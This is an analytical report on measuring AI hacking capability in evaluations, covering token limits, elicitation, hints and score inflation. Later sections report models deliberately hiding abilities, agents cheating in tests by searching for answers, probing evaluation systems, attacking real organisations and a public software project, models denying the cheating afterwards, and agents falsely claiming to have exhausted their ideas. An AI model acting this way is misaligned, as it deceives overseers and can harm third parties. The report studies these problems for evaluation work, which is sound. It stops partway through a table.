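A newer model can get a higher score by solving new tasks, by solving the same tasks with fewer tokens, or by failing less often on tasks it can already solve. McFadyen and colleagues measured each of these separately:

- **Reach** is the share of tasks that the model solves in at least two of its five attempts, which excludes a single lucky success.
- **Efficiency** is the number of output tokens it needs to solve a task within its reach.
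- **Reliability** is the share of attempts that succeed on tasks within its reach.

This analysis included the CTF tasks. In the statistical model, reach on a task of average difficulty rose by 49 percentage points and reliability by 22 points from the oldest AI model to the newest. The newest model's solutions took about a quarter as many output tokens as the oldest's. All three improvements were larger on harder tasks.

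McFadyen and colleagues attribute progress across the benchmarks mainly to reach and reliability, because efficiency improved on only four of the six they analysed. Efficiency improved most on CTF tasks. These efficiency gains make it harder to compare models under a low limit, since a newer model can score higher simply because it reaches the same solutions sooner.

### Repeated submissions and shorter attempts

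McFadyen and colleagues also studied how agents should use a fixed budget, but they left the cyber tasks out of these analyses. AISI had collected the cyber results with only one kind of feedback, so there was nothing to compare them with.

Letting agents submit more than once per attempt raised the success rate on all five other benchmarks, by 6 points on FrontierMath to 17 on Humanity's Last Exam. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting added 25 points when agents were told whether their submissions were correct and 9 when they weren't. The effect of feedback was smaller on SWE-Bench Pro (16 points against 13) and not statistically significant on the other three. These gains count an attempt as solved if any of its submissions was right, even when the agent couldn't know which one. When McFadyen and colleagues scored only the first or last submission in the tests without feedback, success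 rates fell on most benchmarks.

They also compared one long attempt with ten shorter attempts that shared the same total budget, counting a success in any of the ten. The ten attempts did much better on Humanity's Last Exam (61% against 42%) and HealthBench (78% against 50%), where the agent only has to answer a question. When the total budget was close to the maximum, they also did 6 points better on Terminal-Bench and 3 points better on FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro. With smaller budgets they did no better on these three, because each attempt ended before the agent had got far enough. Newer models gained less from splitting the budget, and three of them did worse on FrontierMath when it was split.

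Hacking tasks probably resemble Terminal-Bench more than an exam, because the agent has to explore a system before it can solve anything. But whether one long attempt works better than several short ones can differ from task to task. In the ten-attempt example above, the agent has a 50% chance of success within 8 million tokens. Six independent attempts with that limit would have a 98% chance of at least one success and use at most 48 million tokens, while one attempt with 50 million tokens has a 70% chance. On a task where every solution takes at least 20 million tokens, all six short attempts would fail.

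### The Last Ones at 10 and 100 million tokens

AISI built its cyber ranges to test sustained attacks (Folkerts et al., 2026). One range, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines in four subnetworks. Its 32 steps, grouped into nine milestones, lead from an initial foothold to the theft of data from a protected internal database. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete them.

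In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the average number of steps models completed kept rising beyond 10 million tokens, and AISI expected further gains beyond its limit of 100 million. The Decoder describes a later AISI chart in which older models such as GPT-4o level off early, while the newest improve steeply after the first million tokens.

The curve beyond 10 million tokens is less certain for several older models. AISI made 15 attempts each with Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 Codex and Claude Sonnet 4.5 up to 10 million tokens, but only five each up to 100 million. If those five attempts happened to go better or worse than the rest, the average would shift at 10 million tokens for that reason alone. Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had ten attempts each over the whole range.

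Later results, all for 100 million tokens, come from AISI and from *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

| Model | Full completions | Average steps |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | None | 16 |
| Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | Not given |
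| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | Not given |
| GLM-5.2 | Not given | 11 |
| Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 | 17 |
| Most capable US models by July 2026 (unnamed) | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 | 28.5 |

The 95% interval for six completions in ten attempts is about 26% to 88%. This overlaps widely with the interval given earlier for three in ten, so the two versions of Mythos Preview may differ less in their underlying success rates than in these counts. Models that make similar progress can also differ in how often they finish. Kimi K3 got only one step further than Opus 4.6 on average, but it finished once.

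McFadyen and colleagues found that three of five models were still improving on The Last Ones at 100 million tokens. Sonnet 4.5 had stopped improving at a low level. The newer version of Mythos Preview had also stopped, although AISI had found the first version still improving. The newer version probably stopped because most of its attempts had already completed all 32 steps, so only the few remaining attempts could add progress.

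### Time horizons under a 2.5-million-token limit

AISI also estimates time horizons, which express a model's ability as the length of task it can complete. Testers record or estimate how long each task takes human experts, then find the length at which the model's success rate falls to a chosen level, which is 80% for AISI. AISI estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5, given 2.5 million tokens per task, succeeds 80% of the time on cyber tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

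The token limit lowers the estimate because some attempts fail only for lack of tokens. AISI keeps the limit because older models had the same one, which makes the results comparable, and because without it the newest models succeed too often for AISI to calculate a horizon. An 80% horizon requires some tasks on which the success rate drops below 80%, and AISI's longest task takes 12 hours.

In February 2026, AISI estimated that the horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, compared with every eight months in its November 2025 estimate. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. These growth rates apply to a limit of 2.5 million tokens, and growth without the limit could be faster or slower. Newer models benefit more from large budgets, so the limit probably hides more of their ability than it did for older models, which would make the measured growth too slow. But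 the models have also learned to solve CTF tasks with fewer tokens, which lengthens the horizon under a limit even if they can't solve any new tasks.

For the latest models, measurement is limited more by how short the tasks are than by the token limit. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt within 2.5 million tokens. AISI can therefore tell that the model's time horizon is long, but the upper end of the estimate is very uncertain.

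Some comparisons between models may hold even at a low token limit. AISI matched open-weight models with earlier closed models that had similar success rates at 2.5 million tokens. For instance, it matched GLM-5.2 with Opus 4.6, which had come out four months earlier. When AISI repeated the comparison with 50 million tokens and a larger set of tasks, it got the same matches.

### When more tokens did not help

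The clearest contrary evidence comes from *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), in which a network of government AI institutes tested two unnamed open-weight models, E and F. The institutes gave each model ten attempts at 40 Cybench tasks and 79 InterCode CTF tasks, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt, which they raised to 5 million for some of the tests.

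Doubling the token limit made almost no difference to the success rate, even though about 81% of Model E's failed attempts on Cybench were budget-censored, meaning that they had reached the limit. On both benchmarks, the models achieved nearly all their successes before 1 million tokens.

The transcripts help explain this. In 55% of its attempts, Model E repeated nearly the same reasoning in consecutive turns. In one case, it repeatedly wrote that it was giving up but failed to end the attempt. In its failed Cybench attempts, Model F usually gave up long before the limit and reached it only 19% of the time. Seah and colleagues did not test Model F on Cybench with the higher limit.

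A large share of attempts that reach the limit is therefore a reason to test with a higher one, but it doesn't show that a higher limit will help. AISI's finding also doesn't hold for every model. Still, E and F were weak agents by current standards. They solved about 10% and 8% of Cybench with similar settings, while GPT-5.5 solved 94.1% in Kassianik and colleagues' tests. E and F fit AISI's account of earlier models, which soon stopped making progress.

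One chart in the exercise may also make the curves look too flat. Seah and colleagues pooled the attempts from both experiments to estimate success rates at many limits. An attempt with a limit of 2.5 million tokens can't succeed at 3 million, so if they counted it as a failure there, the estimate beyond 2.5 million is too low. Their separate results for each limit don't have this problem, and they also show little gain from higher limits.

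Raising the budget can also make little difference outside offensive tasks. When Kassianik and colleagues doubled DeepSeek v4 Flash's money limit on a test of investigating security incidents, its score rose only from 73.0% to 73.9%. AISI notes that METR's results suggest large budgets may not help on all software engineering tasks either.

### Telling a true plateau from one that the test causes

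A success curve can flatten because the agent has run out of ideas that work. It can also flatten because a turn limit, a timeout or a full context window stops the agent from using more tokens, even when the token limit is high.

Testers can start by checking how the failed attempts ended. In the benchmarks that McFadyen and colleagues ran themselves, a program ended an attempt when at least three submissions in a row amounted to the same answer. In the tests without feedback, this rule ended 92% to 100% of the attempts on FrontierMath, SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench. Very few of these attempts reached the token limit, so raising it would have changed little. The flat curves on SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench show that the agents had settled on an answer, but a different prompt or scaffold might have got them to try something new. Model F's habit of giving up may also depend on the setup, which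 testers could check by removing the option to give up.

Another way to test whether a plateau reflects the model is to change one condition and see whether the plateau moves. On Humanity's Last Exam, Claude Opus 4 stopped improving before 5 million tokens when it got no feedback. When it was told whether each answer was right, it was still improving at 5 million, so the earlier plateau was a result of the test conditions. A plateau that stays in place after several such changes is more likely to reflect the model, though nobody can try every change.

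When an agent stalls, a stronger agent's result on the same test can rule out some explanations. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, while Opus went on to average 16 steps, so the range and the token limit evidently allowed further progress. But as AISI points out, the curve can't show whether an agent stalled because it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or because it couldn't sustain such a long plan. Testers could distinguish these by starting a fresh agent just before the difficult step. If it succeeds there, the long plan was probably the obstacle.

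### Cost per success and the choice of a limit

Cost per success, a measure that Irregular proposed, falls and then rises as the limit increases. With a very low limit, almost every attempt fails, so the cost per success is high. Raising the limit lets more attempts succeed, which lowers the cost. Beyond some point, most of the extra tokens go to attempts that are stuck, and the cost rises again. AISI and Irregular found this pattern in their results on difficult tasks.

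The ten attempts in the example above show the same effect. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt, they use 23.5 million tokens in total for one success. With a limit of 8 million, they use 58.5 million for five successes, or 11.7 million each, the fewest at any limit. With 50 million, each success takes 26.6 million. Testers who used only the lowest limit would think that hacking this target takes twice as many tokens as it does with the 8 million limit.

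AISI suggests using the minimum to choose a limit that captures most of a model's ability without overspending. This works well for estimating what an attack would cost someone who can restart after a failure, but the limit can be too low for measuring capability. In the example, the success rate is 50% at the cheapest limit and 70% at 50 million tokens.

The same trade-off appears in Kassianik and colleagues' results for DeepSeek v4 Flash on Cybench. With a limit of $0.80 per attempt, the model succeeded in 76.1% of attempts, at $0.34 per success. With a limit of $2.10, it succeeded in 86.4%, at $0.48 per success. The higher limit added $18.45 to the total cost and brought 12 more successes, at about $1.53 each. That is more than four times the average cost per success at the lower limit, but an attacker would pay it for any target worth more than a few dollars.

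The limit with the lowest cost per success also depends on which tasks the testers include. Easy tasks lower it, possibly to a point where the agent has no chance of solving the hard ones, so testers need a separate curve for each level of difficulty. If the agent has never solved a task, the cost per success for that task is undefined at every limit, and testers can't use the curve to decide when to stop.

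## When a low score shows low capability

An evaluator who concludes from a low score that a model lacks a capability is making an argument with two premises:

- Premise: the agent scored low.
- Premise: a capable model would have scored high under this protocol.
- Conclusion: the model lacks the capability.

A low score shows low capability if a capable model would have scored high. The test records usually show whether the agent scored low, so nearly all the doubt is about what a capable model would have scored. Hints, extra attempts and larger budgets are ways to check this. If an agent fails with 2.5 million tokens but succeeds with 50 million, a capable model can score low on the smaller budget, so the first failure was weak evidence of low capability. If the agent still fails with 50 million, a shortage of tokens is a less likely explanation, but the agent may still have lacked a tool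 or refused the task.

Evaluators also have to define "capable", because an attacker who can retry freely can succeed with a much less reliable model than an attacker who gets only one try.

### How far one failure should change the estimate

The strength of the evidence depends on the miss rate, which is the chance that a capable model would fail the test. If a model without the capability always fails, Bayes' rule gives:

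odds of capability after a failure = odds before × miss rate

Suppose that before the test, an evaluator puts the odds that the model is capable at 1 to 1. If the miss rate is 70%, a failure lowers the odds to 0.7 to 1, which is a 41% chance that the model is capable (0.7/1.7). If the miss rate is 5%, the same failure lowers the chance to about 5% (0.05/1.05), so it is much stronger evidence of low capability.

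| Chance of capability before the test | After a failure, miss rate 70% | After a failure, miss rate 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15% | 1% |
| 50% | 41% | 5% |
| 80% | 74% | 17% |

The bottom row applies when there is already good reason to expect the capability, for example because the developer's previous model had it. In that case, even after a low score on a good test, there is still a one-in-six chance that the model is capable.

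Repeating a weak test helps less than it seems to. Suppose a capable model's 70% chance of failing an attempt has two causes. There is a 50% chance that the scaffold lacks something the task requires, in which case every attempt fails. Otherwise, the model fails 40% of its attempts by bad luck. Ten failures in a row almost rule out bad luck, but the scaffold may still be at fault, so the chance that the model is capable falls only from 41% after one failure to 33% after ten. If the testers then make ten attempts with a second scaffold, whose faults are unrelated to those of the first, and all of them fail too, the chance falls to 20%.

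### Tests that a capable model has passed

The most direct way to estimate the miss rate is to run the same protocol on a model that has the capability. This is now possible on AISI's hardest cyber range, Zero Energy, which simulates the hardened network of a research company. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that AISI did not plant a route for the attacker. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it.

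Zero Energy has no planted route, so until a model solved it, a failure there could have meant that no solution existed. The 23 successes in a row show that one does. If the two Astra models represent capable models in general, the successes also rule out a miss rate above about 12% at 95% confidence. With even prior odds, one failure by GPT-5.6 Sol would then leave at most an 11% chance that it was capable. However, the Astra models may be far better than the range requires, and a model with just enough skill could fail much more often.

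The same results show that a tight budget could have badly misled the testers. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and 73.1 million tokens, and GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). AISI's usual CTF limit of 50 million tokens would have stopped at least half of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs. A two-hour timeout, like the one in AgentCyberRange, would probably have given both models a score near zero.

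Neither GPT-6 Astra nor GPT-5.6 Sol solved any of the challenges in Irregular's hardest tier, and there is no such comparison for that tier. Irregular grouped the challenges by predicted difficulty, so the zero may mean that these are as hard as intended. It could also mean that something in the test blocks every agent. If a human expert solved them with the same tools, the second explanation would be much less likely.

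### Other reasons an agent can fail

A capable model can fail for several reasons, most of which leave signs in the transcript, which records what the agent wrote, the commands it ran and the results it received.

| Cause | Signs in the results | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Weak scaffold | The agent forgets earlier findings or writes plans without running any commands | Run the same model in a different scaffold |
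| Missing tools | The agent tries to download or rebuild standard software | Install the software for every task and rerun |
| Stopping early | The agent declares the task impossible with most of its budget left | Remove the option to stop, or hand the work to a fresh agent |
| Refusal | Apologies or policy warnings | Search for these phrases, then rerun a version without safeguards |
| Broken task | No agent ever solves it | Run a known solution from start to finish |
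| Deliberate underperformance | Often none | Train the model further on the task |

AISI searched for several of these signs in 6,390 transcripts from nine anonymised models released between February 2024 and May 2025. Each model attempted each of 71 CTF tasks ten times. Staff first read a sample of the failures, then used programs to measure how common each problem was.

One model did not engage with the task in at least 30% of its attempts. It sent its refusals through the tool for submitting flags, which it used about 60,000 times in 710 attempts. These refusals looked the same as wrong answers in the success rate. AISI concluded that it could not say whether the model could solve tasks the model had never tried.

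Three other models stopped partway through the task, for instance by calling it impossible or asking the user for help. Two reasoning models barely used their reasoning mode, although AISI had set it to high. AISI could not tell which of these problems a better prompt would have fixed. Testers can therefore learn from transcripts what to change, but they have to rerun the task to learn whether the problem they found caused the failure.

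AISI later found a misconfigured prompt in some of its own cyber-range runs, which led the agent to believe, wrongly, that it couldn't solve the task without exceeding its scope (*Incident Report*, 2026). An agent that respected the scope might well have given up, however skilled it was. AISI is adding checks that each task has a correct description and that the intended route works.

### Models that hide an ability

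A model that deliberately underperforms is the hardest case, because it may imitate a weaker model well enough to leave no sign in the transcript. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026), a theoretical paper, argues that behavioural tests show the least a model can do but set no upper limit unless the model cooperates. It predicts that if the model keeps hiding its ability under the test's prompts, a larger budget for the model won't expose it, though a larger budget for the evaluator might. This would limit what the methods in the earlier sections can achieve, since a model that fails on purpose can fail all 100 attempts as easily as one.

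In 2024 and 2025, several research groups tested elicitation methods on models they had trained to hide a known ability. Typically, the model answered badly unless the prompt contained a password. Since the researchers knew how well the model performed with the password, they could measure how much of the ability each method recovered without it. Further training on a few correct solutions often recovered most or all of the ability, and prompting alone was less reliable.

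These results are encouraging, but applying the method to hacking raises two problems. Testers may have no correct solutions to the hardest tasks, and training on easier ones might not be enough. Training can also teach a model something new, so a higher score afterwards doesn't prove that the model was hiding anything. To tell new learning from hidden ability, testers can give the same training to a model they know is weak and see how much it improves. The password models are also an artificial case, and a model that learned to underperform on its own might hide its ability in a way that is harder to undo.

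*What Lies Beyond Perception* also predicts that adding random noise to the weights of a model that is concealing its ability should make it return to its normal answers. Noise should usually make an honest model worse, so an improvement would be a reason to suspect concealment. This test requires access to the weights, which outside evaluators often don't have.

### Testing without the internet

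Until the summer of 2026, AISI gave agents on its cyber ranges access to the open internet, because a real attacker would have it. In July, agents in 10 of 122 runs used it to act against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October, announced tighter controls on internet access and live monitoring, and said most testing could resume.

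AISI staff must now justify giving agents internet access, which they used to allow by default on the ranges. Since then, the most important tests have been the Zero Energy attempts, and AISI ran all of them offline.

Developers have also restricted live internet access. OpenAI now trains its most advanced models on a stored copy of web pages and considers the live internet unnecessary for "most evaluation", according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* reports that Anthropic has turned off live web access in its internal evaluations.

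Insurance Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026) reports that some security experts argue that sealing models off makes their true capabilities harder to see. How much an offline test understates an agent's capability probably depends on what the agent would have used the internet for. OpenAI explains that AISI had allowed access partly so that agents could find their own tools. Testers can replace much of this by installing many tools and supplying stored documentation in advance, but they have to guess which ones the agent will need. They can't easily replace the people an attacker might deceive, so an offline range without simulated employees doesn't measure how well an agent can deceive people.

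The lack of internet access can't have lowered the two Astra models' success rate on Zero Energy, because they solved the range in every completed run. AISI observed, as quoted by Help Net Security, that they built or repaired their own tools. GPT-5.6 Sol may have been worse at this, in which case downloading tools could have helped it more, so its score of zero is weaker evidence of low capability than a zero with internet access would be. AISI could measure the effect by rerunning GPT-5.6 Sol on the range with more tools and a stored copy of the web.

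Offline testing also makes trends harder to read. If a new model scores lower offline than an older one did online, the older model may have had more help, possibly including published solutions. A lower offline score therefore doesn't always mean the new model is less capable.

### What a hint can diagnose

A hint can show which stage of a task the agent is failing at. Testers start without hints and add information one piece at a time until the agent succeeds.

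| Without hints | With the location of the flaw | With a complete list of steps | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | Succeeds | Not needed | The agent can exploit the flaw but didn't find it |
| Fails | Fails | Succeeds | The agent has trouble understanding the flaw or planning the exploit |
| Fails | Fails | Fails | The agent can't carry out the steps, or it refused, lacked a tool or had a broken task |

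If success jumps when testers give the flaw's location, then evidently the target works, and the agent is willing to attack it and has the tools to exploit the flaw. That rules out several of the causes in the earlier table. The agent may still be unable to find the flaw by itself, or it may only have run out of budget while searching, as Claude Opus 4.6 often did in CyberGym-E2E. Testers should rerun the version without hints on a larger budget before concluding that the agent can't find the flaw.

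If an agent never succeeds even when told where the flaw is, it is failing at a step after finding the flaw. It may also be unable to find the flaw by itself, which attempts with the hint don't test because they skip the search. Transcripts of the attempts without hints can help to settle this.

When an agent fails even with a complete list of steps, testers learn little about its ability to plan an attack. They should first check whether the test itself is at fault by having a person follow the same steps in the same environment.

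Small samples can make a jump look more meaningful than it is. Suppose an agent succeeds in none of ten attempts without the location hint and in three of ten with it. If the hint had no effect, all three successes would still fall in the hinted group about 11% of the time. With five successes instead of three, the figure is below 2%.

Changing the agent's starting position can also show where it fails. A network misconfiguration in Zero Energy let the models reach internal systems without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. Their successes are therefore evidence of what they can do with that access, and weaker evidence of whether they could get it. Mathur reports that AISI plans to test starting positions outside and inside the network separately. If a model fails from outside but succeeds from inside, the obstacle is the initial break-in.

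### How large elicitation gaps have been

An early attempt to measure the elicitation gap, in 2024, used 195 tasks in areas such as coding, system administration and research questions, only two of which were hacking challenges. Before OpenAI trained GPT-4 to follow instructions, it solved 5% of the tasks in a simple scaffold. The June 2023 version, which had this training, solved 30%, an improvement about as large as the step from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.

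The researchers then tried to improve on 30%. They adjusted the prompts, added tools and used a second model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, to pick the best of eight proposed actions at each step. The success rate rose to 38%, an increase within the margin of error. They tentatively concluded that it is hard to improve an agent greatly once its developer has trained it competently. But they had only limited access to the model for further training, and they expected that considerable room for improvement remained.

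The experiment is now mainly of historical interest, because its agents stopped improving by 500,000 tokens per task, whereas the newer models in AISI and Irregular's joint experiment kept improving at budgets up to 100 times larger. Its more lasting lesson is that testers can severely underestimate a model if they evaluate it raw or with poor training for agent work.

A case study from June 2026 found a larger gap in a current model. Claude Opus 4.6 had to write instructions that would make another model write poems that a hidden judge would score highly. It could have the judge score up to a fixed number of sample poems. Two simple changes together roughly doubled the final score at every budget tested. The researchers told the agent that very high scores were possible and gave it general advice on experimenting. Whenever it tried to finish, they replaced it with a fresh copy that received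 its notes and files.

With GPT-5.5, just telling the agent that high scores were possible tripled its score, from 0.13 to 0.41. The hacking equivalent is telling an agent that the target has a flaw, which an attacker can say about any target without knowing whether it is true. A test that leaves the agent unsure whether a solution exists may therefore understate what the agent would do for an attacker who claims there is one.

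The case study also shows why testers shouldn't accept an agent's own account of its effort. In one version, the scaffold responded to every submission with an instruction to work harder. In 13 of 15 runs, the agent eventually claimed that it had reached its limit or run out of ideas, although these runs had on average used less than half of the scores available. In another version, the researchers told the agent that it had to use 95% of its budget before it could finish, and it wasted much of the remainder on repeated measurements, so an agent that uses up its budget hasn't necessarily tried hard.

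A more complicated scaffold with several cooperating agents did not help, and neither did a long prompt urging the agent to really try. Judging poems is very different from hacking, so although the doubling shows that a large gap can exist in a recent model, it gives little idea of how large the gap is on security tasks.

### Whether a null result can ever count

If better elicitation is always possible, a critic can respond to any failure by an agent by saying that the testers should have tried harder. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) gives this objection some support, stating that current tests are not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability. It cites a system that gave bomb-building instructions when users asked in Morse code, a flaw nobody had noticed before the system's release.

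Repeated failures can be strong evidence that an agent lacks a capability, even though, as the objection says, they can't prove it. The evidence is stronger when the testers' efforts were more likely to reveal the capability. Suppose again that the agent starts with a 50% chance of being capable, and that each of several improvements, such as a new scaffold or further training, has a 50% chance of revealing the capability if the agent has it. If the improvements work independently, one failure lowers the chance that the agent is capable to 33%, and five lower it to 3%. After five failures, the critic needs a reason to think that a sixth improvement would succeed.

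A capable model may hide its ability in a way that none of these methods can expose. If a capable model has a 10% chance of doing this, the chance that the tested model is capable is still 11% after five failures, and it never falls below 9% however many similar methods the testers try. To lower it further, they need a different kind of evidence, such as a study of the model's internal workings or of how its developer trained it.

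*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that gaps in testing create uncertainty but don't prove that a hidden dangerous capability exists. Someone who thinks a failure can never count as evidence of low capability has to base the decision entirely on what they believed before the test, and would have to treat a small model from 2020 and GPT-6 Astra as equally untested.

Evaluators usually need to show only that the attackers they are worried about couldn't elicit the capability during the period the decision covers. A finite test can support this claim, which is narrower than the claim that nobody could ever elicit it.

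### Attackers' resources and safety margins

One way to decide how much elicitation is enough is to match the resources an attacker could have. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer's policy that ties the resources for elicitation to those of the attackers in its threat models. The policy lists further training, several agents working together, better prompts and any tools that would improve the result. The reviewers gave the policy 75% on this criterion and wanted it to specify what resources it assumes attackers have and how much computing power goes into the further training.

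Those details matter because an attacker may be able to afford many more attempts than a test includes. GPT-6.2 Astra's successful runs on Zero Energy had a median cost of $168. At that price per attempt, an attacker with $10,000 could make about 60 attempts, 20 times as many as a test with three. Even if a test made 60 attempts and all of them failed, that attacker might still be more likely than not to succeed.

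Any limit based on attackers' resources also goes out of date. Prices fall, and people share better scaffolds. An attacker who can't retrain a closed model may soon get a similar model with open weights. Help Net Security reports that Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, citing AISI, puts the wait for a similar open model at four to six months, and that he expects open models comparable to Astra during 2027. A conclusion that relies on attackers being unable to retrain the model may therefore hold for less than a year.

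Safety margins are meant to cover this sort of change. A developer that considers a success rate of 50% dangerous might act at 30%, leaving 20 percentage points for improvements that its testers missed or that someone makes before the next evaluation. The margin has to cover later work by both the developer and outsiders, including anyone who steals the weights and trains the model further.

Nobody has a reliable way to choose the size of the margin. Based on the 2024 experiment, evaluators would add 8 percentage points for better scaffolding, while based on the 2026 case study, they would double the score. The two methods give similar results for a model that scores 10% (18% and 20%), but not for one that scores 40% (48% and 80%). Doubling also leaves a score of zero at zero, so it provides no margin when evaluators are most tempted to conclude that the model is harmless.

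When a model scores zero, testers can give it hints to better measure how far it is from succeeding unaided. If it fails even when told where the flaw is and how to exploit it, an attacker would have to improve it a lot before it could succeed without that help. If it succeeds with one small hint, it is close to succeeding unaided. Testers first have to rule out refusals and broken tasks, which would cause failure at every level of help.

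Even a wide margin can fail when capability rises suddenly between models. On Zero Energy, GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run, so a developer that relied on the older model's success rate would have had no warning. Milestone scores or results with hints might have shown that GPT-5.6 Sol was getting close. A wider margin also triggers expensive safeguards for models that may not need them, and developers who see this happen often will want to narrow it.

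## When a high score overstates capability

A score overstates capability when it is higher than the success rate an attacker could get from the same model on similar targets. Evaluators who give an agent more tools, tokens and attempts are less likely to miss a capability, but they also give it more ways to record a success that an attacker couldn't reproduce, such as looking up the answer.

### Five causes

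| Cause | What the recorded success shows | Who could get the same result |
|---|---|---|
| A hint does the hard part | The agent can do the rest of the task | An attacker who already has the information |
| The environment helps by accident | The agent can finish from an easier starting point | An attacker whose target contains the same mistake |
| The model memorised the solution | It can repeat a known attack | An attacker whose target still has that old flaw |
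| The agent cheats | It can find a shortcut in the test | Usually nobody, since real targets have no answer key |
| The scoring credits the wrong success | The agent did something else that passed the check | An attacker who is content with that other result |

Hints are the easiest cause of an overstated score to correct for, because testers know what they told the agent. GPT-5.5's 68.3% score on the AgentCyberRange networks applies only to an attacker who can make three attempts and has a list of the weak machines and their flaws.

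Accidental help is harder to notice. It appears in the transcripts of successful runs, so testers who read only the failures will miss it. In one CyberGym task, for instance, the agents that found a build directory could test their inputs in a way the testers hadn't planned.

Memorised solutions can inflate scores on any benchmark built from public flaws. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench but 39.0% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. The newer flaws may also be harder, so memorisation may not explain the whole drop. Still, the 39.0% score is the better guide to how the model would do on a flaw nobody has written about.

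Testers can look for memorised answers by tracing how the agent got each flag. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) did this for six models on 240 challenges from four public benchmarks, using two language models as judges. One judge, Claude Opus 4.8, was also one of the models tested, which is a good reason to have a second judge from another developer.

### How often agents cheat in AISI's cyber tests

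In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported on five models that had to find flags in simulated environments. AISI counts an action as cheating when an agent goes outside the task's scope or breaks its rules to reach the goal by an unintended shortcut. The label doesn't imply that the model meant to deceive anyone. The models were not prompted to cheat, but all five tried to in some runs.

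AISI shows the rates in a chart, and The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the numbers:

| Model | Runs with a detected attempt to cheat |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports 475 runs per model. The 95% interval for the cheating rate is 11.3% to 17.5% for GPT-5.4 and 5.7% to 10.6% for Mythos Preview, so those two probably differ. The three models in between are too close to rank. AISI found no clear link between capability and cheating, and thinks how developers train a model matters more.

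The agents searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems that weren't the target, and probed the evaluation software for answers. Some tried several of these in one run. On a task that AISI had accidentally made impossible to solve, the agent ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems, which set off a security alert. AISI says the attempt could have worked against less secure infrastructure.

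The rates are lower bounds because AISI used a language model to check the transcripts for cheating, and the model may have missed some. AISI estimated how much the model misses by testing it on examples of cheating that people had already identified. That estimate could be too low, because the examples don't include cheating that people overlooked.

When asked afterwards, the models did not consistently admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. The Decoder reports that Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning for the action in 87% of its cheating cases, and that GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning gave no sign of the cheating in 40% of that model's cases.

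These percentages count attempts to cheat, many of which may have failed, so they don't measure how much cheating raised the scores. If every detected attempt by GPT-5.4 had produced a success that the model couldn't have achieved honestly, its score would have been 14.1 percentage points too high. AISI reviews transcripts by hand before it publishes capability results and, to the best of its knowledge, none of its published results include a success obtained by cheating. However, the reviewers, like the monitor, can miss cheating.

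### What cheating does to a score

Other audits have found very different amounts of successful cheating. CAISI found that agents succeeded by cheating in at least 0.3% of its Cybench transcripts, after searching the internet for flags and walkthroughs. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 Cybench tasks under three prompts and audited all 1,518 runs. With the ordinary prompt, 37.1% of successes involved cheating, and the worst-affected score was five times too high.

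The same number of runs is always a larger share of successes than of all runs, but this can't explain a hundredfold difference. The audits also covered different models and checked the transcripts in different ways. Whatever the reason for the difference, a reader can't judge how far to trust a score just from knowing that it came from Cybench.

Kouremetis and colleagues also tested prompts that forbade cheating. The cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 18.6% with a standard warning and to 8.5% with a severe one. Honest successes didn't decrease, and for some models they increased. Even with the severe warning, eight models had successes that involved cheating. The agents that still cheated relied less on web searches and more on probing the test's infrastructure.

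Some agents solved more tasks honestly when told not to cheat, so a run in which an agent cheats, like one cut off by its budget, doesn't show whether the agent could have solved the task honestly. Suppose an agent succeeds honestly in four of ten runs, cheats successfully in three and fails in three. Its success rate is 40% if testers count the cheating as failure, 57% if they discard those runs (four of seven), and 70% if they count it as success. Discarding the runs makes the score too high if the agent cheats mostly on tasks it couldn't solve honestly.

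The scoring choice greatly changed the result when METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR estimates time horizons at a 50% success rate, where AISI uses 80%, and it tests software tasks rather than hacking, but the scoring problem is the same. In one task, the agent hid code in its trial submissions to reveal the secret tests. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

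| Treatment of cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
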